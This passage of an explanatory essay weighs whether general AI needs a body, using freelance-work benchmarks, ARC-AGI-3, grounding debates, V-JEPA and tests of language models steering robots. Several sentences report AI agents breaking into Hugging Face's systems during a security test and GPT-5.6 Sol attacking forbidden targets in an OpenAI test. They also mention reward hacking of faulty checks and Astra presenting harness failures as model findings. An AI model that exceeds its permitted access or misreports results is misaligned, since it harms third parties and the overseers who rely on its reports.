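The driving data are weak because owners choose when to use the system, drivers may take over when they don't need to, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. One car company's record doesn't represent robotics in general. Still, the comparison is a rare attempt to measure physical and digital work on the same scale, and the physical task improved far more slowly.

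### Paid freelance work

Most of METR's evidence comes from benchmarks, which developers can run and score cheaply, so they can use reinforcement learning to improve their results. The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients had already paid for. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects span 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work. The average project therefore took a professional about 25 hours and earned $600.

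The agent gets the client's brief and files. In one project, it has to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures. In others, it has to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company or draw a floor plan from a scan and photographs. Human judges compare the result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good.

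The best agent's rate was 2.5 percent when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own output.

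The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9 percent, whereas the human judges had given it 6.25 percent. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program, which current agents do poorly.

In November Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, roughly twice the rates in the same table for Opus 5.5 (21.3), Astra (20.8) and Fable 5.1 (17.9). The reliability of these figures depends on who or what graded the work. Fable 5.1's score is close to the one human judges gave its predecessor, Fable 5, which suggests that the table's scores are comparable to theirs. If so, the best agents' success rate rose from one project in 40 to about two in five in roughly a year, though they still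 fell short of the professional on most projects.

METR's horizons don't predict these results. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. They can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. So an agent with a 16-hour horizon in programming may fail at a 20-minute job in another field.

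Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on tests like these would not show that AI can do a whole job either, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Epoch has tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

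Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch repeated its test with them. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. However, Epoch had already removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the scores low.

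### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 3 press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026). He also said, more cautiously, that people may look back at Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. OpenAI's launch materials make no such formal claim, according to Business Standard.

The result that attracted the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which discards its reasoning after each move, and 99.9 percent with one that let it keep that reasoning. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one seems a fairer measure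 of what Astra can do, since human players can also remember their reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call the result proof of AGI because, according to Business Standard, the benchmark's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. This objection covers more than physical work, since a company's email is also part of the real world and has no fixed list of rules.

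Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI. Of the five tests he had proposed in 2022, only cooking in an arbitrary kitchen requires a body. The other four are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can verify. Software has made clear progress on the last. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Marcus's kitchen test rules out any system that can't control a robot, but someone who accepts the definition he later signed with Hendrycks can't use that test against Astra.

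Other doubts concern agents' abilities rather than their lack of a body. A year before Astra, Karpathy told Patel that agents couldn't replace an employee or an intern because they lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. He expected work on these problems to take a decade. Computer use has since improved much faster than he expected, but Epoch's tests suggest that agents' judgment still lags behind.

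Astra does not meet the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, even when only remote work is considered. It matched the professional on about a fifth of freelance projects, all of them remote. A later model that passed every such test would still fall short of that definition if it couldn't do physical work, because people can't do most American jobs from home.

Some definitions of AGI leave out physical work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but still falls well behind people in important ways on many tasks.

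### What makes software easier to practice on

Much of the progress in software agents comes from practicing on computers, where actions cost very little. The $150 limit for Fable 5's freelance projects was a quarter of the average price that clients had paid, and it bought up to a day of work on a 3D model or an animation. Robots are much less competitive on price. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the same rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Anthropic sells software, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, and a breakthrough in robotics could make prices fall faster.

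Copies of an agent can also work together on one project. In an experiment at Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days, a total of about 22 years of work, and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. A robot maker would need 1,000 robots, and space for them, to collect 22 years of experience in eight days.

OSWorld 2.0 includes 31 imitation websites, among them a bank and an email service, so an agent can get the same expense claim wrong hundreds of times, starting afresh each time, without making a real payment. An agent that gets out of the practice environment can affect real systems. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will attack targets it isn't allowed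 to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

Automatic checking is the most valuable of these advantages, but it is also the one that varies most between tasks. A program can test code thousands of times a minute, which helps explain why agents became good at programming so early. AI companies also use this skill to develop their next models. A program can't judge as easily whether a client would like an advertisement. Even simple checks can reward the wrong thing. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a check that covers only the stops along the way would also accept a driving route. If developers train an agent on a faulty check, the agent gets better at passing the check, whether or not its work improves.

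## Whether physical understanding can be learned without a body

Software agents work best with code and text, but a generally intelligent system should also know that wet plates slip and full cups spill. If a system can learn this only through a body, software agents will always lack some basic physical knowledge, and the necessity claim is at least partly right.

Physical understanding can mean predicting what objects will do or being able to handle them. A person can have one ability without the other. For example, a retired gymnastics coach may see a fall coming without being able to do the routine. Handling objects takes a body of some kind, so the dispute is about whether prediction can be learned without one.

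### Words and what they refer to

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up the word for "horse" and find more Chinese characters, defined by still more characters. They might learn which characters tend to occur together, but never that one of them refers to a horse. Harnad thought a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

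Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to the senses. A child learns by sight to tell horses from cows and stripes from spots. If someone then says that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the child can recognize a zebra the first time they see one. The description works only because "horse" and "stripes" already mean something to the child. Harnad and several colleagues later analyzed dictionaries and found that about 1 percent of the words were enough to define all the others, so the senses may need to supply the meanings of only a few words.

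A model trained only on text lacks even that 1 percent. But most of today's leading models also train on images, and Harnad's example works about as well with labeled photographs as with a trip to a stable. Harnad wanted a robot that could interact with the things its words refer to, but his argument supports the need for sight more strongly than the need for a body that can move.

Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that embodiment is necessary but perhaps not sufficient for general intelligence. They add that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind, but they don't propose an observation that would distinguish the two. Their practical reason for embodiment is easier to test. They think an agent that explores its environment, changes it and gets changed by it will understand it better than one that doesn't.

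### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein tested a question close to this one in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they put them in pairs on a small carousel inside a striped cylinder. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a bar, and its movement carried the other kitten, which rode in a basket at the opposite end. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten's own steps changed what it saw.

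The walking kittens developed normally. They stretched out their paws when lowered toward a table and blinked at approaching objects. When they had to step down onto a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other, they chose the shallow side every time. The passenger kittens mostly failed to reach or blink, and chose a side more or less at random.

This is the best-known evidence that watching isn't enough, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about machines:

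- All three tests measured what the kittens did. A passenger might have seen the drop perfectly well without having learned to connect it with its paws.
- Nothing the passengers saw made any difference to them, so they may have stopped paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens that stayed still but had moving toys to watch could also learn to avoid the deep side.
- After about two days of moving freely in the light, the passengers passed the tests too. They needed some experience of their own, but not much.

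Statisticians have a more general reason to value action. The probability of Y when we see X, written P(Y | X), can differ from the probability of Y when we make X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). Rain is likely when umbrellas are open, but opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. A system that only watches can confuse the two probabilities, but one that can open umbrellas soon learns the difference by trying it. Video helps somewhat to prevent this mistake, because much of it shows people doing things to objects. When a person in a video pushes a cup off a table, the viewer sees the result of someone else's experiment.

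### LeCun's child and the language model

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, bases his case on the quantity of sensory data. In 2024 he compared a four-year-old with a large language model:

1. A language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, that is 20 trillion bytes.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
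3. The two optic nerves have about two million fibers in total. If each carries 10 bytes a second, the child's brain receives 20 million bytes a second.
4. Over four years, that comes to about 1,150 trillion bytes, more than 50 times as much as the language model's text.

The third step is doubtful. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human eye sends roughly 10 million bits a second, or a little over one byte per fiber each second. LeCun himself later used one byte per fiber and a larger body of text, about 30 trillion tokens. With those figures, the child and the model each receive roughly 100 trillion bytes.

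Much of what the child sees is also redundant. The two eyes have nearly the same view, and a bedroom wall looks the same from one minute to the next. Engineers measure redundancy by how far they can compress a file, and the child's total depends enormously on how much of it they remove:

| How to count the child's visual input | Bytes per second | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per nerve fiber | 20 million | 1,150 trillion |
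| 1 byte per nerve fiber | 2 million | 115 trillion |
| A good-quality video stream (5 million bits a second) | 625,000 | 36 trillion |
| Only what people act on (10 bits a second) | 1.25 | 72 million |

The last row uses an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, who looked at activities such as typing and concluded that people make choices at about 10 bits a second. That figure is far too low to measure what a child learns from, since a child can learn from a scene without acting on it. But text is redundant too, and the best language models can compress English to about a tenth of its size, which would reduce 100 trillion bytes to about 10 trillion. On the video-stream estimate, the child is then ahead by a factor of three or four, which is less than the uncertainty in the figures.

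LeCun answers that redundancy helps, because a system that learns by prediction needs something predictable. A stream with no redundancy looks like random noise, and no system can learn from it. He is right, but this means that counting bytes can't show which source a system can learn more from. Children blind from birth receive almost none of the data in this calculation, yet they grow up to reason and talk as well as anyone else. They rely on touch, hearing and movement, so their development is better evidence for the importance of a body than for the importance of high-bandwidth data.

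Even if LeCun's first figures were right, they would not show that a machine needs a body, because YouTube users upload as much video in about half an hour as a four-year-old sees in 16,000 waking hours. LeCun's comparison suggests that AI developers should use more video, but if quantity were the only problem, they could have solved it years ago.

### Why video has taught models less than text

LeCun spent over ten years trying to get neural networks to learn how the world works by predicting video. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he chose video because "if we can do video, we can do everything", and was surprised when the same idea worked so much better on text.

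He attributes the difference to the number of possible outcomes. A language model chooses its next token from a list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give each one a probability. A video model has far too many possible next frames to do that. Even a grayscale patch of 8 by 8 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256⁶⁴ possible versions, a number with 155 digits. Most of the differences between possible frames, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and unimportant.

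LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a shorter list of numbers called a representation. A second network predicts the representation of a missing or future piece rather than its pixels. The encoder can therefore omit the details of the leaves and still record that there is a tree. The training method has to prevent the encoder from giving every video the same representation, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. LeCun compares good representations to good scientific theories, such as the law relating the pressure and temperature of a gas, which works because it ignores the individual molecules.

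Sergey Levine, who ran Google's grasping experiments and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, offers another explanation in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). He suggests that language models learned about the world from the writing of people who had already learned about it, rather than learning as those people did. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". It let the models copy some of the results of human learning without having the learning method that produced them. A video model can't do the same, because nobody has already picked out what matters in the video.

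Researchers often compare AI models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall, but they draw different conclusions from the comparison. For Levine, the shadows that a language model sees come from human minds. In "Beyond Language Modeling", researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality and say that language models have learned to describe shadows of objects they have never seen, according to The Decoder. A more optimistic team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argues that text and images are both shadows of the same world, and that models trained on either are coming to represent that world in similar ways, according to Quanta Magazine.

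The MIT team tested its hypothesis by giving pictures to vision models and matching captions to language models, then checking whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. If a vision model places a beagle close to a poodle and a fox, a language model should place the caption "a beagle" close to the captions for those animals. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers said they didn't know whether this was strong or weak. Text therefore contains some information about how things look, though this experiment can't show how much.

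Levine's explanation implies that language models should do badly where there are no human solutions to copy. That was a reasonable expectation in June 2025, but its strongest form has become harder to defend since GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games by experimenting. Those games are still much simpler than a kitchen. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, raises a related doubt about whether a model that predicts words well must also have a model of the world.

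Levine thinks robots can get around the problem with video because having a task lets them focus on what matters. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he gave the example of a camera pointed out of a window. A system that tried to predict everything in view could spend all its time on the ice particles in the clouds and never get to the pedestrians, while a robot that has to cross the street can focus on the pedestrians. Levine also said that someone who watches a year of assorted sports would get much more out of it if he knew from the start that he had to play tennis than if he found out afterward.

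This is a good argument for giving a system a purpose, but it doesn't show that the purpose must be physical. A software agent that plans a delivery route or checks a building design also has a reason to notice some things and ignore others. Levine himself said that purpose was not a complete solution.

### Spatial intelligence and the world of atoms

In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark." She thinks they lack spatial intelligence, the ability people use to park a car or catch a set of keys. She writes that leading models that handled both images and text rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that they couldn't find their way through mazes or predict basic physics.

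Some of these claims were too strong even then. In a test from late 2024 that Li helped design, people and models watched short videos of rooms and answered questions about them. People scored 79 percent, about 33 points more than the best model. But the models came closest to people on estimates of size and distance, two of the abilities on Li's list, and did much worse on questions about directions and routes. In September 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its video generator Veo 3 could solve 78 percent of small mazes within ten attempts by producing a video of the path. The previous version solved 14 percent.

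Li's remedy doesn't require a robot either. She wants world models that can generate consistent 3D scenes, accept many kinds of input and predict the results of actions. She expects to train them largely on images and video from the internet, supplemented by simulated data, depth measurements and touch. Her company, World Labs, sells such models, so she has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. In July 2026 it moved closer to robotics by acquiring SceniX, which works on simulation for robots (Li, Li and Casado, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*).

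When the roboticist Eric Jang left Google for the humanoid maker Halodi, later renamed 1X, he predicted that "humanoid robots will index the world of atoms" as web crawlers index the internet (Jang 2022, *All Roads Lead to Rome*, a post about his choice of job). A human-shaped robot can go wherever people go and use whatever they use, so it could in principle record everything people experience. Jang suspected that physical skills are hard for machines because they make up most of intelligence, which would mean that Moravec's paradox is not a paradox.

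Jang presented this as a contrarian bet. He wrote that humanoid companies would "win everything" if embodiment turned out to be the bottleneck. His own schedule was one year to create value for customers, five to solve manipulation and twenty to solve AGI. Two years later, he argued that AGI with and without a body should arrive at roughly the same time, because both kinds of developer face the same engineering problems, such as searching huge logs and detecting when a model is in a situation it can't handle. That doesn't follow, because a team that has to wait for a robot arm to move could solve the same problems much more slowly than a team that doesn't.

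Jang used to think home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation recorded in customers' homes, but by September 2026 he had changed his mind. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026), he writes that he now thinks developers can get broad competence from other sources and add a small amount of data from the actual robot. He estimates that a typical collection includes a few million hours of first-person video, a few hundred thousand hours from handheld grippers, and tens of thousands of hours from teleoperated robots. A particular demonstration may need only a few more hours on the robot itself.

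If Jang is right, people wearing head-mounted cameras are doing most of the indexing he had expected humanoids to do. The data still comes from bodies, but the bodies are human. The model gets only the recordings, much like the kitten in Held and Hein's experiment that was carried in a basket and saw motion it did not control.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept Harnad's problem and reject the conclusion that a machine needs a body to solve it. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings by tying them to something outside the symbols, and embodiment as having a presence in physical space. Their argument has five steps:

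1. They compare five definitions of intelligence and conclude that a system is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
2. Prediction doesn't need grounding at all. Language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone.
3. Motivation requires a way to rank some situations above others. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, for instance from a person who says which of two answers is better.
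4. To understand cause and effect, an agent must act and see what changes. This requires an environment with consistent rules, but not a physical one.
5. To learn from experience, an agent needs a ranking and a method of improving. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both and had no bodies.

They conclude that intelligence requires grounding and interaction, and that a body is one way among others to get them.

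The fourth step is the most important, and software agents illustrate it. An agent that deletes a file and sees a program crash has learned what "delete" does the way a child learns what "drop" does, but it has learned nothing about "slippery" or "heavy". Because a system can have grounded meanings for some words and borrowed ones for others, the argument shows that a bodiless agent could be intelligent about computers, but not that it could understand kitchens.

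Ma and Narayanan reply that general intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, because intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, whatever that is. This definition makes their conclusion too easy to reach, because a program that had mastered only a spreadsheet would qualify, and few people would call that program general.

They also think a bodiless system could acquire physical intuition, since neural networks have learned about gravity from images alone. But they concede that learning this way is very inefficient and that a body "may be the only tractable way". That concession could satisfy a defender of the necessity claim who cares about what engineers can build.

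Ma and Narayanan's main example is a hypothetical language model with tools and a memory that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares the income from each line of business and expands the best one. It relies on a cooperative human's body and bank account when a website requires proof that the visitor is a person, or when someone has to transfer money. The human follows the model's instructions and contributes no ideas.

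They also write that AI will probably arise first in a body, because it is hard to build a consistent artificial world with enough detail. Their own example of the internet undermines this, because it is a real environment in Etzioni's sense and nobody has to simulate it. If an agent can become intelligent there, the difficulty of simulating physics is no reason to expect robots first.

Part of the disagreement with Fellous and colleagues is over definitions, since they count a simulated body as a body and Ma and Narayanan don't. By Ma and Narayanan's definition, a program that learned everything it knew in a simulated kitchen would refute the claim that a body is necessary, but by Fellous and colleagues' definition it would not.

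### Learning physics by watching

Developmental psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is gone. Babies tend to look longer at this than at an ordinary outcome, which suggests they expected the ball to be there.

In early 2025, researchers at Meta ran a similar test on V-JEPA, a video model based on LeCun's design. They measured surprise as the difference between the representation the model predicted and the one it computed from the actual video. On a standard set of clip pairs, each with one possible and one impossible clip, surprise was higher for the impossible clip 98 percent of the time. A version trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that accept video input, did little better than guessing.

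V-JEPA had no body, so at least some basic physics can be learned by watching. But the clips were simple computer animations. A few months later, Meta published a harder set with more varied and realistic scenes. Most models scored close to the 50 percent expected by chance, while people were almost always right.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew a similar conclusion from video generators. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he said he used to think a system would need to act in the world, perhaps as a robot, to understand intuitive physics. Veo 3, which learned only from video, surprised him by producing believable liquids and materials. His company sells Veo, but it also builds robots, so he had some reason to prefer his earlier view.

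Believable video is weaker evidence of physical understanding than it seems, because people are easy to fool about physics. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, researchers including some of Hassabis's employees filmed real experiments, such as a ball rolling into a row of objects, and had video generators continue the footage from its opening moments. A score of 100 meant that a generated video matched the real event as closely as two recordings of that event matched each other. The best model scored about 30, and the most realistic-looking videos weren't the most accurate. The study predates Veo 3, the model that impressed Hassabis, so it didn't measure that model's accuracy.

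V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a more demanding test, because it used what the model had learned by watching to control a robot. It worked in three stages:

1. The encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The software hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict the representations of the hidden parts. The videos came with no information about forces or motor commands.
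2. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, which included the arm's movements. The predictor learned what the scene's representation would be after a given movement.
3. To give the robot a task, a person showed it a picture of the desired result. The software tried out many possible movements in the model and chose the one that brought the scene closest to the goal.

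If s is the representation of the current scene, g that of the goal picture, and P(s, a) the predicted representation after movement a, the software looked for the movement that made the distance

|P(s, a) − g|

as small as possible. The arm made that movement, took a new picture and planned again.

Meta tried this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. The arms reached a given position every time. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a model trained on much more robot data, succeeded in 15 percent of attempts with the cup and 10 percent with the box.

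These tasks were easy, and the researchers did the higher-level planning for V-JEPA 2 by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps in each pick-and-place task, such as the cup in the gripper. The model took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. It was sensitive to camera position, so the researchers had to try several positions to find one that worked. Physical Intelligence's robots, which learn from far more robot data, do much harder tasks much faster.

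Still, V-JEPA 2 was trained on at least 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. The passengers in the kitten experiment could use their eyes normally after two days of walking around, because they needed movement to connect what they saw with what they did. The 62 hours of robot data apparently did something similar for V-JEPA 2. The ratio alone doesn't prove that the model learned mostly from video. To show that, Meta would have to train the same predictor on the same 62 hours with an encoder that had never been trained on video.

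Video also leaves out some physical properties, such as weight. A box full of books and an empty box look identical until somebody lifts them. A model can learn to guess the weight from the way a person's back bends, but it can't check the guess. An agent without a body could make up for some of this with measurements, since engineers have published tables of the friction and density of thousands of materials. Researchers can test, without building a robot, whether it could combine the tables and the videos well enough to predict what an unfamiliar object will do. They could ask it to predict the results of new physical experiments, carry out the experiments, and compare its score with that of people who had handled the objects first.

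## General-purpose language models in control of robots

V-JEPA 2 needed 62 hours of robot recordings before it could plan an arm's movements. Since 2025 several groups have skipped that stage by connecting a general-purpose language model, built mainly for conversation and office work, to a robot and giving it a task. This tests fairly directly how much physical skill a system can get from text, images and practice on computers. Results have changed so fast that those from 2025 are a poor guide to models released a year later.

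### Delivering butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a robot without hands, so that clumsiness couldn't affect the result. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera and a lidar, much like a robot vacuum cleaner. A language model controlled it in the usual agent loop, with commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo", "go to this point on the map" and "send a message". The researchers split the job of delivering butter to someone into five smaller tasks, added a full delivery as a sixth, and ran each task five times per model.

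The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts, or 40 percent. Three people who operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance, averaged 95 percent, so the robot itself did not cause the models' failures.

Many of the failures involved other people. In one task, the robot had to notice that the customer had left the spot marked on the map and ask where they were. Every person did this, but no model ever did. In another, the robot had to wait until the customer confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 announced its arrival and docked at its charger six seconds later. Kirsh had predicted this kind of trouble for a household robot that couldn't take another person's point of view.

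The models were also bad at finding their way. When the robot could travel only four meters per command, they kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, ignoring walls. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training in reasoning about physical settings, completed 8 of 30 attempts, fewer than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the extra training hadn't solved the problem.

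### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

A language model can take on a larger or smaller share of controlling a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compares four arrangements, mostly in simulation, using twelve models from Anthropic and its competitors.

| Arrangement | What the language model does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every movement or motor force | Completed 0 to 5.5% of tasks with an arm |
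| Programmatic control | Writes a program that then runs the robot | The best kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Policy control | Gives orders to a trained policy, or corrects its proposals | Much better than direct control |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs a reward and trains a new policy | Never got a fallen humanoid to stand up |

To control the arm directly, the model output seven numbers that set how the gripper should move. It then received new camera images and force readings and chose the next move. The tasks were simple kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 percent). MolmoAct, a VLA built for robot arms, completes 86 percent of such tasks, according to Understanding Robots.

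In one experiment, Berman and colleagues put a small red X on the view from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X and find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a ten-task subset, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 percent. Depth maps and labeled outlines of the objects made little difference. These results suggest that the model often had a workable plan but failed because it couldn't judge where the gripper was, which is close to Li's complaint about spatial intelligence.

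In the policy arrangement, MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On familiar tasks, every language model made MolmoAct's results worse. Mythos Preview interfered too often, overruling movements that would have worked. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct's training had not prepared it for and that it could never complete alone. On these, the general knowledge of the better language models helped somewhat, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

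Language models are also too slow to control a walking robot directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing takes about 83 commands a second. A language model responding without reasoning first could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

The physics of a fall shows why this gap matters so much. A robot standing on its feet behaves like a pole balanced on end. If nothing corrects a small lean, it grows over a time t by a factor of about

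e^(t/τ), where τ = √(L/g)

L is the height of the robot's center of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a small humanoid whose center of mass is 0.7 meters high, τ is about 0.27 seconds. At 83 commands a second, a lean grows by about 5 percent in the 12 milliseconds between commands, which the next command can correct. In 2.5 seconds it would grow by a factor of more than 10,000, so even a lean of a hundredth of a degree would make the robot fall.

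For this reason, the researchers paused the simulation of the legged robots each time the model was computing. Those scores therefore estimate what the models could do if they were fast enough. The simulated arm didn't need these pauses because it was bolted to a table and could stay still while the model computed.

Navigation was an obstacle as well as speed. The researchers also tested the language models on a real four-legged robot, where a trained policy handled the walking and the models only had to steer. No model could steer it through one lap of the office hallways. Some failed to detect that they had reached a turning, and others continued as if they had turned when they hadn't. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot at speed toward the door.

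### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after Anthropic published these results. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on real robots, gave it control of a robot arm and asked it to put a block into a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts (95 percent), while Anthropic's Fable 5 had succeeded 5 percent of the time. With only 20 attempts, Astra's long-run rate could be as low as 75 percent, but the gap between the two models is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Unlike most earlier systems of this kind, Astra specified the gripper's positions itself instead of relying on a robot policy to carry out its instructions.

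Robocurve also asked Astra to fit a puzzle piece into its slot, and Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts. A block can land anywhere in a bowl, while a puzzle piece has to be in nearly the right position and at nearly the right angle.

The same weakness appears in Astra's most widely reported result. For a short time it had the highest average score on RoboDojo, a benchmark from a group of universities, ahead of specialized models from Physical Intelligence and the Allen Institute for AI. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at the individual tasks. The simulated part of RoboDojo has 42 tasks in five categories: generalization, precision, long tasks, memory and open tasks. Some need careful movement, such as putting tubes in a rack. Others need only basic handling and some thought, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible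 number. Astra did very well on tasks that needed thought but struggled with precise work, while the best specialized models did the opposite.

An average over such a mixture depends heavily on the proportions. In an invented example, half of the 42 tasks reward reasoning and half reward precision. One model scores 80 percent on the first half and 20 on the second, and another scores 30 and 68. The first model leads 50 percent to 49. If the organizers add two more precision tasks, the second model leads 49.9 to 48.6, although neither model has changed. Astra's top place therefore showed that reasoning counted heavily on RoboDojo, but it was poor evidence that Astra handled objects better than its rivals.

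Astra also had to stop for several seconds of processing between movements. Other general-purpose models of the time were no faster. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to complete Generalist's test with the paper-covered bowl, compared with seven seconds for a specialized model.

Roboticists disagreed about what would follow. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra would not take over the field because it was too slow and reacted too poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also much too large to run on board a robot, so a robot that relied on it would need a smaller onboard model for when the connection failed.

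### Harnesses, cost and the autumn's progress

By November the choice of harness could matter as much as the choice of model. Robocurve reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 97 percent of attempts at its six easiest tasks with one harness and 66 percent with another.

A smaller Robocurve experiment shows how a harness can make such a difference. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it waited for a new response from the model after every command. The modified controls let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once.

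| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Including failed attempts, the cost per success fell from about $329 to $13. The lower figure still works out to about $190 an hour, more than nine times the $20 wage assumed earlier for a remote operator. That operator could also look after dozens of robots, and most people can stand up three bottles in a few seconds. A small specialized model needs far less computation for each movement than a general-purpose one.

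Precision seems to have improved as well. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index, and by late November general-purpose language models held the top two places. The odds that the leading system would complete a precision task had risen 21-fold in three months, after no measurable progress in the year before. An increase of that size would raise a 5 percent success rate to about 52 percent.

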